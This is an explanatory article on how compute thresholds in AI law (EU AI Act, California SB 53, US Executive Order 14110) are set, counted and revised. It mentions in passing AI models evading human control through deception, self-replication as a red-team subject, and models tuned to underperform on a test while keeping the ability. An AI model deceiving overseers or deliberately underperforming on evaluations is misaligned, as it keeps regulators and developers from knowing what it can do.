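# How compute thresholds in AI law are revised, and whether they should be raised, lowered or left alone

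## What a compute threshold measures and why it goes out of date

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on how much calculation went into training an AI model. A developer whose model exceeds it takes on legal duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents, most of which don't apply below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act currently sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, a transparency law for the largest AI developers, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, also used 10^26 (Federal Register, 2023). *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for a US federal law from the AI company Anthropic, would use 10^25.

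Compute thresholds stay fixed while chips, training methods and models change, so somebody needs the power to revise them. Whether to raise or lower them depends on what they measure.

### Operations, training and use

Compute thresholds count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition or one multiplication. Engineers rate a chip's speed in FLOP per second, but the thresholds concern the total number of operations, regardless of how long they take. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. Performing 10^25 operations in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips, and in practice it would take more, because chips never run at their full rated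 speed.

An AI model of the kind these laws address is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters using data so that the model's output improves. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. The first stage of training, and traditionally by far the largest, is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text across trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training follows and consists of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

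Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs. It can be large, because many models now reason at length before they answer, and it can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI at the point of use, found that every existing threshold regime is based on training compute and that none imposes a duty tied to inference.

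It is harder to decide whether post-training compute should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out. They argued that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance concerned pretraining, that fine-tuning then usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. Lawmakers chose to include it. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory clauses at its head, include pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

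The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains which compute counts towards the EU threshold. The Commission is the EU's executive body and enforces this part of the Act. If a developer has a model write 100 practice texts, keeps the best ten for training and does not publish them, the compute used to write all 100 counts. Compute used for safety evaluations and failed experiments does not count. Nor does the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from, a technique called distillation. This last exclusion leaves a gap, because a distilled model can inherit abilities that came from somebody else's compute.

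### Estimating the total

For a standard language model the arithmetic fits on one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent models route each token through only some of their parameters, so using the full parameter count would overestimate their training compute.

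Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is under the EU line. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens comes out differently:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This one is almost four times over the EU line and still well short of California's.

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross 10^25 FLOP too if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, or if post-training and private synthetic data added another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Among the real but anonymous models the European Commission examined, one with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while another with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model was trained on eleven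 times as much text.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission's example is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. At 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin makes no difference for the 70-billion-parameter model, since 6.3 × 10^24 plus 30% is 8.2 × 10^24, which is still below the 10^25 threshold. But a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may be over the threshold.

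### Why lawmakers chose compute

A practical advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross it, because they have to reserve the chips and secure the money in advance. The AI Act's recitals rely on this, stating in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons that training involves "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". A law can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Test results are available too late to trigger such duties, and user numbers are available even later.

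Large amounts of compute are also expensive. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of chip time at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and preliminary experiments. Those prices are out of date, but ten times the operations still cost about ten times as much. A high enough threshold therefore tends to exempt universities and small firms without naming them.

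Compute thresholds rely on an empirical link between training compute and what a model can do. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, by which a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls as training compute grows, and models with lower loss have tended to perform better on practical tasks. This link also makes a compute threshold hard to evade. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test while it keeps the ability the test is meant to measure, but cutting compute with a given training method generally produces a weaker model.

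Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, could confirm a compute figure without seeing the model's design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it examined all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

### A proxy for risk, not a measure of it

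Compute is linked to harm through three loose correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and software companies can defend themselves.

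Besides the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's guidelines use a much lower one, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds that lower threshold tenfold but does not count as general-purpose, because it can do only one thing. It is more worrying when a threshold misses a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk.

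Researchers disagree about whether a proxy this rough belongs in law. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a literature in which some think thresholds are desirable if done well, some would avoid them as poor proxies, and others would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, points out more generally that any threshold gives most weight to what is easy to measure, even when the risk itself is hard to measure.

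Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold only as an initial filter to pick out models worth a closer look. Evaluations of the model itself would then determine which safeguards it needs. That seems right. If crossing the threshold only triggers a report and some testing, the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake just has some paperwork to do, whereas banning that model would be very hard to defend.

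### Why a fixed number ages

Whether a threshold is out of date depends on its purpose. It may be meant to mark a level of capability that people think dangerous. This requires a constant-capability threshold, which legislators lower over time so that it keeps marking the same abilities. A threshold may instead be meant to pick out the leading models of the day, whatever they can do. In that case it should be frontier-relative, which means it is set as a fraction of the largest training run so far and rises with it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) leans towards the second purpose, since it says updates are to keep the threshold singling out "the most advanced models as the state of the art evolves".

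Three changes make a fixed compute threshold go out of date. The first is better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. As training methods improve, a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability (a gain in "algorithmic efficiency"), so a model below the threshold today may do what only a model above it could do before.

As training runs get cheaper and larger, more developers can afford to cross the threshold and the leading models exceed it by a wider margin, which is a reason to raise it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. By November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was putting leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

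The threshold can rise if society gets better at stopping AI-assisted attacks or if models near the threshold turn out to be harmless, but it should come down if attackers multiply or defences fall behind.

### What the number does in law

How much a badly placed threshold matters depends on what the law uses it for. Executive Order 14110 required companies above its threshold to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters and the results of red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. A later order revoked it on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

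In the AI Act, the compute threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the law draws automatically but that the affected company may disprove. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act can correct for a threshold that is too low or too high, because the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on grounds such as its number of users.

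SB 53 has neither, and uses the number as part of a definition. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained one or begun to. Capability doesn't affect coverage, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the definition even if it is more capable than one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. The heaviest duties fall only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's proposal also uses a compute threshold to define who is covered, together with a test of revenue or research spending. A definition leaves the least room to correct mistakes in individual cases, so it depends most on someone revising the number.

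| Instrument | Number | Legal job | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Triggers a report | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments |
| AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | 10^25 FLOP | Creates a rebuttable presumption | The Commission, by delegated act (a binding measure that Parliament or Council can block) |
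| SB 53 (enacted 2025) | 10^26 operations, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning included | Defines who is covered | The California Legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| Anthropic's federal proposal (2026) | 10^25 FLOP, plus a revenue or spending test | Defines who is covered | Not settled; a federal agency would review the criteria at least once a year |

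## The US executive order's 10^26 reporting rule and its revocation in 2025

Executive Order 14110 let the Secretary of Commerce change its compute threshold without a vote in Congress. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 makes revision that easy. Yet the order lasted less than fifteen months, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025, and the Secretary never changed the threshold.

### What companies had to report

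The order gave the Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. It defined these models mainly by what they could do. A model qualified if it had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across many contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, such as helping non-experts build biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards that blocked these uses.

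Section 4.2(b), as printed in the Federal Register, added conditions that a company could check in advance by calculation. The main one covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations matters because chips can do some training work in whole numbers, which a count of only floating-point operations would miss.

For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the gap. The likely reason is that biological models are much smaller than language models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would not have covered them.

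The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the speed the European Commission uses in its example. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, or about 23 days at half speed. The government would therefore have known where the largest training runs could happen even if a developer failed to report one.

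Developers had to report the results of red-team tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on these tests, developers had to report any results they had on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

### The Defense Production Act

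The legal basis for the reporting rule was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president broad powers in the name of national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Governments have mostly used it for one-off studies of industries that matter to defence (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). One of those studies, in 1994, was about artificial intelligence.

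Several prominent Republicans called the reporting requirement unlawful. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued that the Act is an emergency law and that presidents shouldn't use it in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to military production. Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, answers that Congress has since widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and that nothing in the Act rules out a continuous survey. Presidents of both parties have also used the Act for purposes well outside arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock's argument seems stronger on the wording of the statute, though no court ever ruled on the question.

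Using this law limited what the threshold could do. Section 705 lets the government collect information, so a company that crossed 10^26 had to answer questions about its model but didn't have to make the model safer or delay its release.

### An interim number with no deadline

The order's 10^26, 10^23 and cluster figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions that would trigger a report. Section 4.2(b) instructed the Secretary to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" those conditions, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

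This power was very broad. The "technical conditions" did not have to involve compute, so the Secretary could have replaced the 10^26 threshold with test scores or used both. The order also used 10^26 as an interim threshold for when US cloud companies would have to report foreign customers' training runs, and the Secretary could revise that too.

But the clause set no deadline for the first definition and no interval for the "regular" updates, although reporting had to begin within 90 days. Since reporting could already run on the interim figures, the Secretary could postpone the definition indefinitely.

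The clause also did not indicate whether the number should rise or fall. If the threshold was meant to find models with the dangerous abilities in the order's definition, the Secretary would have had to lower it as training methods improved. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handled the reporting, seems to have expected it to rise. In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS predicted that more companies would cross the threshold as the technology spread, and added that updates to the technical conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". Updates would have that effect only if they made the conditions harder to meet, most obviously by raising the number.

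### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce collected its first reports through a mandatory survey. BIS sent it on 26 January 2024, 88 days after President Biden signed the order, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Boak (2024) reported the new requirement three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", which one survey could not provide, so BIS proposed a permanent rule on 11 September 2024. The rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the country, with no exemption for universities.

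Anyone in this group who was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have had to email BIS by the next quarterly date (15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October). BIS would then have sent questions, allowing 30 days for the answers and seven days for answers to any follow-up. The questions had to cover the subjects the order had listed for developers' reports and other matters of safety, reliability or national security, and BIS could add to them. For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report.

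BIS kept the 10^26 figure and changed the conditions around it:

| Condition | The order's interim version | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training run of more than 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links over 100 gigabits per second, one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, links over 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

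Requiring faster links would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the single-site condition would have brought in machines spread over several buildings. BIS also specified that the speed meant performance "without sparsity". Sparsity is a hardware shortcut that skips zeros and raises a chip's advertised speed.

The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it was less clear about how to count post-training. Its definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the duty to report depended on a "training run", and the proposed text had no rule for adding separate runs together. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run crossed the threshold, even though the model took 1.2 × 10^26 in total. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting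 later training towards the model's total.

The reporting burden was light. BIS estimated it at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds. The estimate could be as low as zero because the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" in 2024 and was set to catch the next generation.

BIS had asked for comments on the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to basing them on compute, on behalf of the think tank Center for Data Innovation. The developers who would have had to report were less critical. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, secure handling of the replies and more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national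 security. No leading laboratory objected to mandatory reporting itself.

Bullock concluded in October 2024 that BIS would probably adopt some version of the rule soon, and that reporting would continue unless the next administration scrapped it. The comment period closed on 11 October, just over three months before the change of president, and BIS did not finish the rule in time. It would have become section 702.7 of the federal regulations on industrial surveys, but that part still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026, according to *National Security Industrial Base Regulations* in the eCFR, the online version of the federal code. Commerce thus never completed the definition that section 4.2(b) required, and the interim numbers stayed in place until the order ended.

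### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Executive Order 14148, in the Federal Register (2025), lists it by number and title among more than seventy actions of the previous administration, on subjects from climate policy to the pandemic. The introduction criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI. The revocation didn't require an argument that 10^26 was too low, too high or the wrong kind of measure.

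The same order required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House bodies, to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. A second review, limited to AI, followed three days later under Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The president's advisers on science, AI and national security had to identify any action under Executive Order 14110 that might hinder "America's global AI dominance", and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so. Until those changes took effect, agencies had to grant every exemption the law allowed.

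A final BIS rule would have been harder to remove, since repealing a regulation normally takes another round of public notice and comment. But it might not have made much practical difference, because an administration that disliked the rule could have granted exemptions or stopped sending companies questions.

### What lapsed and what continued

The order required the Secretary to make companies report. When it was revoked on 20 January 2025, that duty lapsed, along with the interim thresholds for models and clusters and the Secretary's duty to update them. The revocation changed less for companies, because their one-off survey was already over and the quarterly reporting duty had never taken effect.

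The power to survey AI developers did not depend on Executive Order 14110. BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act, on Executive Order 13603, and on its existing survey regulations. Executive Order 13603, an earlier order that delegates the president's powers under the Act, is not on the list of revoked orders, and the survey regulations remain in the Code of Federal Regulations. As long as the Act is in force, a Commerce Secretary could survey AI developers again, using a different threshold, without a new law.

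Voluntary arrangements continued after the revocation. The leading laboratories had already promised to share some safety information with the government, though Bullock notes that they could choose what to share and when. NIST also had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. By May 2026, five laboratories had voluntary testing agreements with the government, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

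The government can learn more about a model from such testing than it would from a quarterly form. But a company can decline to take part, and there is no threshold that outsiders can use to determine which models the government should have seen.

### The number outlives the order

The history of the reporting rule shows how fast a president can act on a compute threshold. A mandatory survey followed less than three months after the order was signed, and a single line in another order ended the scheme. Even a voluntary measure can be precarious. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report that in May 2026 the White House invited the heads of the largest AI companies to watch the president sign an order on voluntary review of frontier models, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. A version of that order appeared on 2 June.

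The June order, Executive Order 14409, has no compute threshold. It calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models it covers, based on their ability to carry out cyber operations. This ability is closer to the risk than a count of computing operations, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. The resulting framework was still unpublished in October 2026, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed the models it covers among the details that outsiders could not determine.

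The 10^26 figure survived because California put it into SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed eight months after the revocation. The state did not adopt the order's lower biological threshold. Under the order, the 10^26 figure was a stopgap that a cabinet member could replace at any time. Because it is now part of a statute, a change of government is much less likely to remove it, but it is also much harder to correct.

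A draft federal bill of 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws that regulate the development of AI models, with some limits, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development*. If Congress passed it in that form, California's threshold could be overridden too, although that would require a vote in Congress, which revoking the executive order did not.

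## The European Commission's power to amend the 10^25 presumption

The European Union put its compute threshold in a statute, as California did, but also let its executive, the European Commission, change it. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 presumption by delegated act unless the European Parliament or the Council (the body of national governments) objects. The Commission has had this power since 1 August 2024, but the AI Act Service Desk's text of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original number.

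The first draft of the Act regulated AI systems according to their use and contained no compute threshold. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the negotiations, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank. CERRE regards one-dimensional numerical thresholds as a marked departure from the original, technologically neutral design. The 10^25 figure dates from the agreement Parliament and Council reached in December 2023, when GPT-4 was less than a year old.

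### What the presumption is meant to find

A model belongs to the systemic-risk category under Article 51(1)(a) if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model also belongs if the Commission decides under Article 51(1)(b) that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^25 figure appears only in Article 51(2), which treats exceeding it as rebuttable evidence of high impact capabilities.

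Under Article 51(1)(a), a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP enters the category as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, without any decision by the Commission. This rule is hard to apply because it requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" for evaluating capabilities, which the European Commission's 2025 guidelines leave to future delegated acts. Until then, a provider (the company placing a model on the EU market) has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses the compute threshold, or a separate threshold for companies that modify a model already in the category. Compute therefore determines most classifications, although lawmakers expected capability tests to share that role.

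### A duty with no deadline

Article 51(3) provides that the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Article 52 uses the weaker "is empowered" for the Commission's power to amend the designation criteria in Annex XIII. Because "shall" is the language of obligation, the difference suggests that lawmakers meant Article 51(3) to be more than an option. The Commission's guidelines obscure this difference by paraphrasing Article 51(3) with "is empowered" too.

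But the obligation applies only when an update is necessary, and the Act sets no deadline, review interval or test for deciding when that is, so the Commission has to judge for itself. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission may decide when to adopt such measures if a law doesn't specify the timing.

Parliament, the Council or a member state could sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, when the EU's General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals by the 13 December 2013 deadline set in the chemicals law. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so a claimant would have to prove that 10^25 is so plainly out of date that the Commission could not reasonably leave it unchanged. The most natural reading of the article is that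 the Commission must act once the number no longer reflects the state of the art, but has wide discretion in judging when that happens.

### Which way "the state of the art" points

Article 3(64) supports setting the threshold relative to the most advanced models. If the presumption exists to find models that match the most advanced ones, it works badly once models far behind the leaders exceed the threshold. The Commission accepts this premise in its guidelines, where it expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change over time. Suppose the leading models take 10^27 FLOP to train, the rough figure David Sacks gave in November 2026. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about an eightieth of that compute, and it would be odd to presume it is among the most advanced.

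Recital 111, which explains Article 51, is less clear. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, it describes the number as an "initial threshold" that should be "adjusted over time". It also requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. A threshold well below the frontier could meet that standard if the models just above it were dangerous. The recital uses "state of the art" to refer to how capability is measured, and says compute was "one of the relevant approximations" when the Act entered into force. On this reading, keeping up with the state of the art could mean relying less on compute and more on benchmarks. Article 3(64) should carry more weight, though, since recitals help to interpret a law's articles but cannot override them.

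Neither Article 51(3) nor the recital indicates whether the number should go up or down. Both give algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of reasons for a change, and the Commission could cite the first to lower the threshold or the second to raise it. If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given capability, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 10^25, so a threshold meant to track a constant level of capability has to fall to 5 × 10^24. If new chips perform twice as many operations per euro, the budget that used to buy 10^25 operations buys 2 × 10^25, so a threshold meant to keep exempting developers with smaller budgets has to double.

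The definition in Article 3(64) helps to choose between them. If every developer adopts the better methods, the leading models improve too, and the model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is still behind them. Under that definition, algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold only when it lets models trained with modest compute catch up with the frontier, for example by learning from a leading model's outputs.

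### How a delegated act becomes law

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to delegate to the Commission the power to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. Parliament and the Council keep control of the essential elements.

Article 51(3) clearly allows the Commission to raise the threshold to 3 × 10^25 or 10^26. The Commission could not use this power to redefine high-impact capabilities, give providers new duties or abolish the systemic-risk category. It is less clear whether the Commission could set a threshold so high that no developer could reach it. Doing so would formally change only a number, but it would also leave a presumption that Parliament and the Council enacted with no effect, and a court might well find that the Commission had exceeded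 its power.

Article 97 sets out the steps, and *Chapter XI* on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both its original and its 2026 wording. The Commission first consults experts designated by each member state, but it does not need their approval. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Under Recital 111, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, should engage with scientists, industry and civil society.

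After adopting the act, the Commission must notify Parliament and the Council simultaneously. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the act but not rewrite it. Objecting is difficult because Article 290 requires a majority of all members of Parliament, including those absent, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

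Parliament or Council can also revoke the delegation at any time. This would end the Commission's power to make further changes, but any threshold already in force would stay valid. The delegation lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or Council opposes this at least three months before the end. The Commission has to report on the delegation nine months before the end, by about November 2028.

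Article 97 sets only the length of the objection period. The other durations below are estimates that assume the Commission already has its evidence and wants to move quickly.

| Stage | Shortest realistic time | If Parliament or Council extends the period |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and consultation of national experts | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Public comment, revision, translation and adoption | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
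| Objection period | 3 months | 6 months |
| Publication and entry into force | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Total | A little over 6 months | A little over 9 months |

If the Commission started in December 2026, a new threshold could apply from about June 2027, or September with an extension. Early clearance by Parliament and Council might save two months, but only if nobody wanted to contest the change. An ordinary amendment of the AI Act is not always much slower. The EU passed its 2026 amendments in about eight months, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to publication in July 2026. The main advantage of a delegated act is that Parliament and Council do not have to agree on a text, and opponents need a majority to block it.

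### Correcting the threshold one model at a time

The Commission can correct some of the threshold's mistakes without amending it, because the Act has a rebuttal procedure for models that cross 10^25 but are far from the frontier. *Article 52* of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before the main pretraining run begins. They must report the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how they arrived at it.

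The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification, most obviously by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof and should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size, data and expected use of tools. The Commission then considers, among other things, how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

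Promising good safeguards does not help a provider rebut the presumption, because in the Commission's view the model would still pose the underlying risk and the provider would have to keep managing it. The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end, but it can reverse its decision if the facts change substantially or if the provider gave it misleading information.

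Since the test compares a model with the most advanced ones, a provider just above 10^25 has an easier case each time the most advanced models improve. Rebuttal can therefore exempt some of the models that a higher threshold would exclude, but only one at a time and at the provider's expense. It is also a procedure for exceptions, so if most models between 10^25 and, say, 5 × 10^25 deserved an exemption, it would be more sensible to change the threshold.

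Designation corrects the opposite mistake, a model that belongs in the category although its training took less than 10^25. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate anything. Annex XIII, as printed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria that it has to take into account:

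- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as estimated cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high once the provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU
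- the number of registered end-users

A small but very popular model could therefore qualify, as could a distilled model that performs like a much larger one.

The weakness of designation is that it can take effect too late. A provider has duties from the moment its model meets the 10^25 threshold, which may be during training, whereas a provider whose model the Commission designates has them only once it learns of the decision, perhaps months after release. If it has already published the model's parameters, measures to protect them from theft are no longer useful. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

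The Commission also designates models whose providers do not notify it that they have crossed the threshold. The providers' duties then apply from the date the model crossed it, and the Commission may fine them. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of all systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The Commission could make designation more useful by amending Annex XIII, for example by adding a criterion for inference compute, which the current list omits. But this would require a delegated act under Article 97, with the same objection period as a change to the 10^25 threshold, so it would be no quicker.

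### Moving the threshold by changing what counts

The Commission can change which models cross the threshold more quickly through its guidelines. As a general rule, they require providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. They also include rules for several less obvious cases, besides those described earlier for private synthetic data, failed experiments and distillation.

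The compute used to train an existing model counts if a developer merges that model with others or starts from its parameters, but not if the developer distills it. For example, if a parent model was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer that continues training from its parameters with another 10^24 FLOP has a total of 4.1 × 10^25, well above the 10^25 threshold. A developer that instead uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new, smaller model on the parent's outputs adds only the compute used to generate those outputs, if they are not public, and may well stay below the threshold.

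Developers may also leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and calculations that a chip repeats only to save memory. They need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Many chips perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer that switches to such numbers can perform more operations in the same chip time. This is one way greater hardware efficiency pushes models over a fixed threshold.

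The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can amend them without asking Parliament or the Council. It has warned that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. For example, a model with 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP of countable compute and a reward model that took another 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold today. If the Commission decided to count reward models, the total would be 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider would have to notify the Commission, even though Article 51 had not changed.

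The Commission has used this flexibility before. The 10^23 criterion for recognising a general-purpose model exists only in the guidelines, and the Commission changed its value after the public consultation of April and May 2025, before publishing the guidelines in July. It did so after concluding that some of the models it had used as reference examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

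The guidelines are not an authoritative interpretation of the Act, which only the Court of Justice can give, and they could hardly exclude the kinds of compute that Recital 111 names, such as fine-tuning. New counting rules would also affect only developers that rely heavily on a particular technique, whereas a new threshold would affect every developer.

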